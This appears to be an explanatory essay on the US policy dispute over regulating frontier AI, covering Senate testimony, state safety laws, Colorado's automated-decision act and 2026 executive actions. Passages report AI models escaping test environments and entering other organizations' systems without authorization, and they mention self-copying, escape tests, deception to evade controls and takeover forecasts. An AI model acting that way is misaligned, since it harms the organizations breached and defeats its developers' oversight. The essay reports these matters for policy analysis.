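# AGI Governance, Light-Touch AI Regulation and China: The Dispute in US AI Policy

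## The two camps and how they formed

Since 2023, politicians, companies and campaigners in the United States have argued over how much the government should regulate the firms that build the most capable AI. Most lean towards one of two loose camps. The AGI-governance camp wants binding rules on those firms, mainly to prevent catastrophic harm. The competitiveness camp mainly wants American firms to stay ahead of China's, so it wants the rules to be few and practical.

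Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, though definitions vary. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, called it "a weakly defined term" in his written *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) to the Senate, but defined it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields.

The rules in dispute mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training such a model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that developers get mostly from advanced chips. Regulators can measure compute, so it is a convenient way to set the threshold for which models a rule covers. Any rule also imposes a regulatory burden, or compliance cost, which is the money,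 staff time and delay involved in following it. Much of the dispute is about how heavy that burden is and whether it matters in competition with China.

### Origins in 2023

The argument took its present form with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published on March 22, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while developers and outside experts wrote shared safety protocols. If the laboratories would not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. In the longer term, they wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of compute, and liability for harm that AI causes. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause would not affect other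 AI research or products already on the market. Early signatories, according to The Decoder, included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter's page now lists 31,810 signatures.

No pause followed, but eight weeks later two companies put forward competing plans at a Senate judiciary subcommittee hearing. *Transcript: Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2023) records the exchanges. Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the license away. Licensing here means requiring developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model. He also proposed independent audits and safety tests, such as testing whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. He told Senator Mazie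 Hirono that the license was meant for systems approaching AGI, not for the models of the day. A compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models need a license, he said, but he preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. Small companies, researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules.

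Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified beside Altman and disagreed with him. She asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules on particular uses of AI that are strictest where the risk is greatest, with impact assessments for high-risk systems and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. She did not think the country needed a new agency, though she allowed that some tools might need a license. Her proposals were use rules, which govern what people or firms do with AI, whereas Altman was proposing a development rule, which governs how a company trains, tests or releases a model, whatever its later purpose. Montgomery also told the senators that the European Union's planned AI Act fitted her approach very well, but two years later the competitiveness camp was citing European AI rules as the mistake to avoid.

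Senator Lindsey Graham also raised China at the hearing, warning that Congress would never get the rules right without doing something about "the China part of it". Investors made China the center of their answer. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay of nearly 7,000 words, which Guzman (2023) described as a manifesto in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*. Andreessen dismissed the idea that AI could want to kill anyone and accused some advocates of regulation of protecting established firms. But he wrote, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), that "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance".

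A month later, Andreessen described on Joe Rogan's podcast how this argument worked in Washington. In *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*, Mollman (2023) reported him saying that officials who began by wanting to damage the technology companies would start saying those companies had to succeed once he mentioned China. Andreessen added that he considered the contest with China more important than the domestic debates. Anyone who thinks the China argument is a cover for commercial interests can quote his account, which shows that he found the argument useful, but the interview gives no sign that he disbelieved it.

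### What each camp holds, and what its opponents say

Members of the AGI-governance camp argue that developers are building powerful systems that, in the words of the pause letter, no one can "understand, predict, or reliably control". They believe competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone, so safeguards have to come from outside the companies, bind every frontier developer, and become stricter as a system's potential effects grow.

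Their opponents give a different account. The best known in Congress is Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. In *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*, a statement on the committee's website, he said he had trouble seeing misinformation, discrimination or security problems as existential risks, or even as reasons for new regulation. "Let's pause before we regulate," he said. In another statement, which the committee headed *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, the first source he named for the push for rules was "wealthy and well-connected AI entrepreneurs".

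Critics usually charge that the camp frets about a far-future risk and that its rules would serve incumbents' interests. The pause letter's signatories did worry about nonhuman minds replacing humanity, but they also asked about propaganda and lost jobs. The future they worried about has also come closer. In his 2025 testimony, Altman recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told the Senate in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. OpenAI, he said, was now confident of reaching it during President Trump's time in office. A company raising money has reasons to predict fast progress, so that forecast deserves some discount. It is harder to discount OpenAI's decision to put Astra, a model it was about to release, in its own "critical" category for cyber capability, which Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported in September. That category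 requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

The competitiveness camp argues from history. Cruz opened a Senate hearing in May 2025 by saying that whichever country leads in AI will shape the global order of this century, and that America has to beat China. His model was the internet of the 1990s, when Congress deregulated telecommunications and, in 1998, put a moratorium on internet taxes, while Europe regulated heavily. He said the two economies were nearly the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He warned that audits, risk assessments and certifications would burden AI startups, developers and users with "heavy compliance costs". The comparison with Europe is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Cruz credited the gap to both technology and the shale boom, and the shale boom had little to do with internet law.

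Critics answer that companies have been citing Chinese competition to Congress for years. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter essay from the AGI-governance side, collected examples. Mark Zuckerberg had raised Chinese competition when Congress was considering privacy rules, and a trade association whose members included Google, Amazon and Apple had cited the American technology lead in arguing against antitrust bills. This record is a fair reason for suspicion, but the claim about AI could still be true and needs testing on its merits. The essay argued that the United States was far enough ahead in 2023 to adopt guardrails, even if they slowed innovation somewhat.

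Nearly everyone in the debate now says they want to beat China, but this shared goal settles few of their policy disagreements. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* described a September 2025 summit at which Cruz cited the race as a reason to oppose safety regulation, while Navrina Singh, head of the AI-governance company Credo AI, said America would lose it without a safety framework that customers trust. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, measured success by market share, which would favor selling abroad. Axios concluded that people can use the race to argue for almost any position.

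### Two published accounts of the split

In *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, a 2025 memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, Mike Sexton called the sides "Doomers" and "Accelerationists". He presented Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the leading doomer. Yudkowsky expects a superhuman AI to kill everyone on Earth and wants governments to shut down the data centers that train AI, including those run by militaries. Sexton traced Yudkowsky's influence through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded research centers on AI risk. He presented Andreessen, who has written that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", as the leading accelerationist. Sexton noted that Andreessen had invested in the venture capital firm that Vice President JD Vance co-founded before entering politics.

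Sexton called both of these groups fringe, and his labels fit the ends of the spectrum better than the people in between. A senator who wants frontier developers to report incidents is not a doomer in Sexton's sense. Sexton's own position also falls in the middle. He opposed licensing because he thought it would entrench incumbents, and he called deliberately slowing AI "a fool's errand". But he also wanted more federal resources to counter rogue AI, and public-private work to check that models stay aligned with human interests.

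The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described the dispute as a conflict between two narratives rather than two groups of people. In the first, AI might escape human control, so the world should slow down and act together. In the second, AI is a race between nations, so America should speed up and treat safety rules made in advance as obstacles. The group found that the two narratives lead to directly conflicting policies and thought it odd that "many of the big players" wanted to believe both.

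It preferred a third narrative, in which AI is one more part of a global digital economy. On this view, the important questions are who adopts AI, what it costs and what it earns. American and Chinese firms depend on the same supply chains, users choose products from both, and the benefits of competition cross national borders. This is a useful corrective to talk of a race with a finish line, but it fits frontier models less well. The group's own chronology attributes a White House order of June 2026 on reviewing new models to the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at finding software vulnerabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency seldom gets involved in the launch of an ordinary digital product. Officials may have overreacted, but whether they did depends on how dangerous the models are, which is the question the AGI-governance camp has been asking all along.

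### Altman's change of position

On May 8, 2025, Altman returned to the Senate for the hearing that Cruz opened with his history of the internet. Lima-Strong (2025) published the exchanges in *Transcript: Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing*. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. The other three executives on the panel said that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set AI standards. Altman thought this could help but was not needed. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, noted how little he said about safety, a subject he had raised dozens of times in 2023.

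Altman had reversed himself on his main 2023 proposal, since a license above a capability threshold is a form of prior approval. But when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, "some policy is good". He explained the shift by saying that he had learned more about how the world works and was now more afraid of policy going too far.

Others looked to his circumstances for an explanation. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) placed the reversal in the context of a change of party in power and the shock of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had come close to American ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who worries about AI risk, guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The testimony doesn't rule out either conviction or convenience as his motive.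 While arguing that American companies must win on products, Altman did concede that he was "talking my book a little bit", an investor's phrase for promoting what one already owns.

By 2026 he was working with a kind of advance review. In July, Fortune (2026) reported him saying that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before it released GPT-5.6 to the general public. In September he called the administration's voluntary review of Astra "a productive process", according to Axios, and said that closer engagement with governments would matter more as AI advances. Although voluntary review is not licensing, it is much closer to his 2023 plan than his 2025 testimony was.

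### Who stands where in 2026

The table lists the main people and organizations by their public positions, with dates where available. In the table, "superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds human ability, and an "open-weight model" is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it.

| Nearest camp | Person or body | Position | Source |
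|---|---|---|---|
| AGI governance | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it (September 2025; 134,015 signatures) | Future of Life Institute |
| AGI governance | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Shut down the data centers that train AI | Sexton |
| AGI governance | 1,324 employees of AI companies | Develop international tools for pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of, automated AI development (July 2026) | Internet Governance Project |
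| Competitiveness | Ted Cruz | Put beating China before safety regulation; let firms apply for temporary relief from rules (September 2025) | Axios |
| Competitiveness | Marc Andreessen | Do not slow AI at all | Sexton |
| Competitiveness | Nvidia, with over 100 companies including Google, IBM and Microsoft | Do not restrict open-weight models (July 2026) | Internet Governance Project |
| Parts of both | OpenAI | Few binding rules, with voluntary government review before release (2025–2026) | Axios |
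| Parts of both | Anthropic | Keep advanced chips from China (2025); support pacing (2026) | Internet Governance Project |

Business lobbies mostly stand with Cruz; the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) endorsed his approach on the day of the May hearing. But even Cruz has said "we must do both" about accelerating AI and managing its risks, and the Senate Commerce Committee used the phrase as a headline. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at the same hearing that pre-approval requirements would slow innovation. He later said that the federal government should be able to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews".

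The Trump administration has been the least predictable of all. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, in which he praised the country for refusing to stifle AI with burdensome regulation. In the same order, he asked developers to give federal agencies access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, but said he was not creating any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls (limits on giving certain technology to foreigners) on two of Anthropic's models, according to the Internet Governance Project. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

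Anthropic faces the sharpest accusation of inconsistency. The Internet Governance Project counts it among the supporters of the pacing letter, and considers it incoherent to seek a worldwide slowdown, which would need China's cooperation, while trying to deny China advanced chips. Pursuing both aims is diplomatically awkward, but the beliefs behind them are compatible. A person can think that AI might cause a catastrophe and also that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. The beliefs conflict only when a rule would slow American developers enough to let Chinese ones catch up, which depends on what the rule requires.

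## Rules on building models and rules on using them

Whether a rule slows American developers depends first on whether it applies to them. Development rules bind the company that makes a model, while use rules bind whoever uses AI for a particular task, such as screening job applicants or setting insurance prices. If a company trained a powerful model and nobody ever used it, the company would still have duties under a development rule, but nobody would have any under a use rule.

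Members of the AGI-governance camp favor development rules because they think a model can do serious damage before it has any customers. Some evidence for this emerged in 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases of its Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without authorization, after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment. Rules on using AI in hiring or lending could not have prevented these incidents. The camp also favors development rules because a handful of companies train frontier models and millions of people use them, which makes developers easier to supervise.

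Many self-described pragmatists would rather regulate how AI is used than how it is built, as IBM's Christina Montgomery urged the Senate to do in 2023. The same model can write birthday cards and reject mortgage applications, and only the mortgage decision seems to need a rule. Banks, hospitals and employers already have regulators. This reasoning works well when a known organization uses AI on an identifiable person, but less well when a criminal ignores the rule or a model does something nobody intended.

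Real laws often mix the two approaches. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the example of a law on chatbots. A law that regulates only how companies offer chatbots to the public is a use rule, but one that makes companies change how they train or test a model before release is harder to classify. The classification could have legal consequences, because a draft bill in Congress would override state laws on development but not those on use.

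### From a published policy to a license

The lightest development rule requires developers to publish a safety policy explaining which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Officials do not approve the policy, but anyone can read it and ask whether the company is following it. Incident reporting rules also require developers to tell the government when something has gone seriously wrong. A law that imposes these duties but does not require developers to get permission is called a transparency law.

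An outside audit is a heavier burden, because the developer has to open its records to people it does not control. How much heavier depends on whether the auditors only check that the developer followed the law and its own policy, or judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

The strictest rules let the government keep a model off the market, either by giving officials the power to block a release or by requiring a license. A developer that needs a license has to wait until officials approve, while under a blocking power it can go ahead unless they stop it. The difference matters most when officials are slow or undecided.

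None of the three states with laws on frontier models has gone further than an audit.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both became law in late 2025, according to the Daily Herald, a year after California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

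All three laws address catastrophic risk, meaning certain risks that a frontier model will cause deaths, serious injuries or major property damage in a single incident. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. A company that trains only smaller models has no duties under these laws, whatever its revenue. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which Illinois defines as those with annual gross revenues above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

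The Future of Privacy Forum found that the duties are much the same in each state. A large developer has to publish a safety framework that covers:

- the level at which it considers a risk catastrophic, and how it will reduce that risk
- how it protects the model's trained parameters from theft
- who inside the company is responsible
- how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally

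Developers also have to review the framework every year. With each new frontier model, they publish a report on its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of their risk assessments. California and Illinois protect employees who report violations, and require companies to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

The table shows where the laws differ. It draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison and, for Illinois's penalties, on a client note by the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

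| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | Late 2025 | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
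| Regular filings on ownership | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

Illinois was the first state to require an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, a narrower question than whether its models are safe. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers' duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

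These laws are light compared with what Altman proposed in 2023. No official has to approve a model, and a $3 million penalty is 0.6 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer in Illinois, although penalties for several violations could add up. The reporting duty may also not cover some events that worry the AGI-governance camp. Under the state laws, a critical safety incident generally involves actual harm, such as an injury or a loss of property, or a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls, so a model that broke into another company's network without damaging anything might not count.

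The laws still reach well beyond the three states, because developers sell the same models nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine called them a de facto national standard. Dougherty (2026) reported state lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. Pritzker said he was acting because many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". He may be right about some of them, but people can also oppose state laws because they want one national law.

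### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado tried a use rule in 2024, when it became the first state to pass a broad AI law. The law covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place, housing or medical care. It required developers of these systems and organizations using them to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in automated decisions. Organizations using the systems also had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's impact every year and tell people when AI was involved in a decision about them.

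The law gave developers duties, but it was still a use rule because its requirements depended on the kind of decision a system helped to make. They would not have applied to a powerful model that nobody used or sold for the decisions the law covered.

The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" even as he signed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025, but that August they postponed the start date from February to June 30, 2026. In spring 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law. The Justice Department joined the suit in April through a task force it had created to challenge state AI laws, according to Davis Polk (2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while the court considered the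 case.

By then a group of business representatives and consumer advocates convened by Polis had proposed a replacement. Legislators passed a version of it by an overwhelming majority, and Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. The new act, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care, the risk-management programs and the annual assessments, leaving mostly a right to know and to object. An organization must give notice that it uses an automated system in important decisions. If a decision goes against someone, the organization has 30 days to explain the outcome and the system's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and cannot simply defer to the software.

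The act partly or fully exempts many organizations. Insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms generally count as compliant, and health-care organizations covered by federal medical privacy law are largely exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, usually after giving the organization 60 days to fix the problem. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

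The new act is due to start on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by then. His office filed a draft on August 11 and scheduled a public hearing for October 26, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). A court could still delay the start if xAI asks for an injunction and wins. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline for that request at June 11, 2026, but the National Law Review reported that it falls 28 days after the final adoption of the rules. Even the slimmer act did not satisfy the Federal Trade Commission, according to Arnold & Porter (2026).

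### Which kind of law burdens more people?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who sides with the AGI-governance camp, argued that a law about remote dangers can be more practical than one about everyday uses of AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, he wrote, require a few very rich companies to do things they can easily afford. Colorado's 2024 act would have applied to every school, hospital and business that used AI to make important decisions. He predicted "a constant miasma of fear and bureaucracy over small businesses and nonprofits", and expected that some of them would never adopt AI.

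Alexander divided the AI race with China into compute, models and applications, and thought America was comfortably ahead in the first two. He thought China's best chance was in applications, by getting AI into factories, schools and drones faster. If he was right, a rule that discourages ordinary organizations from using AI does more damage to America's position than one that slightly raises the cost of training a model.

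He was right about who has to comply. In Illinois, the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, while even Colorado's narrower replacement covers anyone doing business in the state who uses AI in the listed decisions and lacks an exemption. His prediction about schools and small firms is harder to assess because the 2024 act never took effect.

His comparison is also weaker evidence about remote and present harms than it seems. Colorado's legislators chose to make their act broad, and could have limited it to large banks and employers. A development rule with no compute threshold would cover university laboratories and hobbyists. Counting the organizations that must comply also leaves out the people the law protects. Colorado's act reached many organizations because many make decisions that can deprive someone of a job or a home.

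Safety laws may also become stricter than the ones Alexander described. In 2025, he expected advocates to ask next for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. Illinois required audits the following year. He thought complying with such additions would still be cheap, but that is a separate question from what kind of rule they are.

Still, Colorado's experience weakens the case that use rules are the easy, practical option. The state adopted one, then removed most of its substance before it took effect, after industry and the Trump administration objected. Over the same period, three large states adopted development rules.

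### Is a voluntary review a license in practice?

Executive Order 14409, President Trump's June 2026 order on reviewing new models, is about development, but no developer has to take part. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies first create a classified set of tests for how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its new model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two sides choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defenses.

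The order's 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Press reports often describe the period as a 30-day review before release.

The administration had already announced voluntary agreements with several developers on May 5 for early access to their models, according to EY. Trump then planned to sign a broader order on May 21, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI czar. One result was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30.

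The order does not legally require developers to get a license. A developer can decline to take part, and the order sets no penalty for declining and gives the government no power to block a release. It also says that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance".

Critics worry that companies will be pressured into taking part in the voluntary system. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance now at the lobbying firm BGR, wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory. Law firms soon told clients to take the system seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive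 Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) warned that taking part might become an industry norm. If every competitor submits its models, a company that refuses will have to explain why to customers, investors and officials.

The order also raises due process problems. The tests are classified, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn why its model is on the list. The order sets no deadline for the NSA director's decision, provides no appeal, and creates no rights enforceable in court. A licensing law would normally include published criteria and a way to challenge a refusal. Compared with a license, an informal review could therefore be easier for companies that get on with the officials and harder for those that do not.

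The administration's answer is that the order makes participation voluntary, requires the government to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and bars agencies from using this section to create a license. On that view, developers have nothing to appeal, because the NSA director's decision does not force anyone to do anything.

This answer is correct about the review, but the disclaimer covers only one section of the order and does not limit officials' powers under other laws. Later that month, for example, officials placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. OpenAI made changes during its talks with officials before it released GPT-5.6. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may therefore find the review hard to refuse, even though it is not a license.

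### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In September Trump turned from reviewing models to asking companies to supervise themselves. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies. The short document is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Jensen Huang signed for the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta.

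Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also make sure that its models do not hack into systems.
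2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and update their standards. "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," they wrote, but they promised to carry them out either way.

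As written, the accord's outside audit goes further than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and it resembles the audit that Illinois will require from 2028. Illinois's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company does not do the audit. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino noted.

The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The competitiveness camp can cite the accord as evidence that companies will adopt safeguards without a law. The AGI-governance camp can answer that six of the most important companies in AI have now called outside audits "critical", which makes it harder for those companies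 to argue that a law requiring audits would be an unreasonable burden.

### Advocates of rules against present harms

Some of the people who most want to regulate AI belong to neither camp. They care about discrimination, privacy, children's safety and what companies are doing with AI now. One of their main organizations is the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy and civil rights.

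Like the AGI-governance camp, EPIC wants binding rules and supports states' right to make them. But SB 53 would not help someone who loses a job because of a biased screening tool, and some advocates of safety laws have little sympathy for efforts to prevent such bias. Alexander called algorithmic discrimination "a poorly-defined concept from the 2010s". He considered laws like Colorado's a threat to American adoption of AI, and said the people who care most about the race with China give these laws some attention but focus mainly on export controls.

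EPIC conflicts more directly with the competitiveness camp. The lawsuit that the Justice Department joined particularly targeted the algorithmic discrimination provisions of Colorado's act, which xAI said violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC regretted the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements". It also noted that the new act exempts many of the organizations most likely to use automated decisions and does not let people sue companies that violate their rights under it. In EPIC's view, the compromise that made the law practical for business also removed much of its value to the people it was meant to protect.

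Children's safety has more momentum. Colorado's attorney general is writing rules for a new state law on chatbot safety alongside rules on automated decisions, and the Future of Privacy Forum counted five major chatbot proposals in Congress. Such measures can affect both the development and the use of AI. A duty to check users' ages applies to how a company offers its chatbot, while a duty to make the chatbot refuse certain conversations with children may mean changing how the company trains the model.

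## The case for governing AGI before it arrives

Members of the AGI-governance camp want lawmakers to regulate frontier developers before their models match human abilities, and before anything terrible happens. Their argument has five premises:

1. Very capable AI may arrive within years.
2. It could cause a catastrophe, because people misuse it or because its developers lose control of it.
3. Competition stops companies from holding back on their own.
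4. A law passed after a catastrophe comes too late.
5. Rules on a few developers would lower the risk.

People can accept some of these premises and reject others, and the rules they should support depend on which ones they accept.

### How soon very capable AI may arrive

Critics had some reason to call AGI a far-future risk in 2016, when OpenAI's Greg Brockman put it 10 to 100 years away. By late 2026, many of the people who worried about AGI were concerned about what might happen in 2027.

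Their forecasts shortened because AI has begun to speed up its own development. Developers use models to write code, run experiments and, increasingly, decide which experiments are worth running. Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each generation of models helps to build a better one, could make progress much faster. The most detailed evidence is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Anthropic gave METR unusual access. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup.

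That estimate was the biggest reason forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which would count as AGI on most definitions, would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

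There are good reasons to doubt these dates. The forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's report, so their models may be unreliable in either direction. Outsiders also can't check METR's conclusions properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, noted that capabilities were growing faster on Anthropic's own benchmarks but not on independent ones from the research group Epoch AI. It also cited a slower forecast from a simple METR model, in which AI can do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

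Other forecasts vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. He also found many skeptics. Any of these forecasts could be wrong, but the camp's worry is no longer about the far future, since some of the forecast dates fall within the term of a senator elected in November 2026, which runs through 2032.

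### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-developed case against treating AGI as an emergency. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accepted that AI might transform society as much as electricity or the internet. But they expected this to take decades, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt it all take time. A hospital can't benefit from a better model until someone has built a medical tool with it and the staff have changed how they work. They rejected scenarios of a sudden takeoff and predicted that people would stay in control of AI and that more and more jobs would consist of supervising it.

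In July 2026, Narayanan added a condition, telling a machine learning conference that the framework was correct unless some discontinuity occurred, such as one caused by RSI (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). A month later, he and Kapoor reported from two case studies that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) could not yet do open-ended AI research.

In September, Narayanan argued that companies can hand most research tasks to AI without causing an intelligence explosion. He cited software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they ship products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expected people to remain a bottleneck because some essential work is too hard to specify as a task. He did not base his argument on the weaknesses he and Kapoor had found in AI agents, since developers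 might soon overcome them.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker reason to doubt predictions of catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Slow adoption also matters less inside a frontier developer, because the company that builds a model can start using it at once. Narayanan's human bottleneck is a better objection in that case. METR's November 2026 estimate is some evidence against it, but research could double in speed and then hit the bottleneck.

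The economics blogger Noah Smith had published a guest essay arguing that no intelligence explosion was imminent. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) thought that debating whether one will happen might be the wrong way to discuss AI safety. Some of the most worrying evidence does concern models that already exist.

### Misuse

In its June 2026 policy proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Criminals could use such a model to attack hospitals or power grids. IFP cited research showing that available models can design working viral genomes and beat virologists on questions about laboratory problems.

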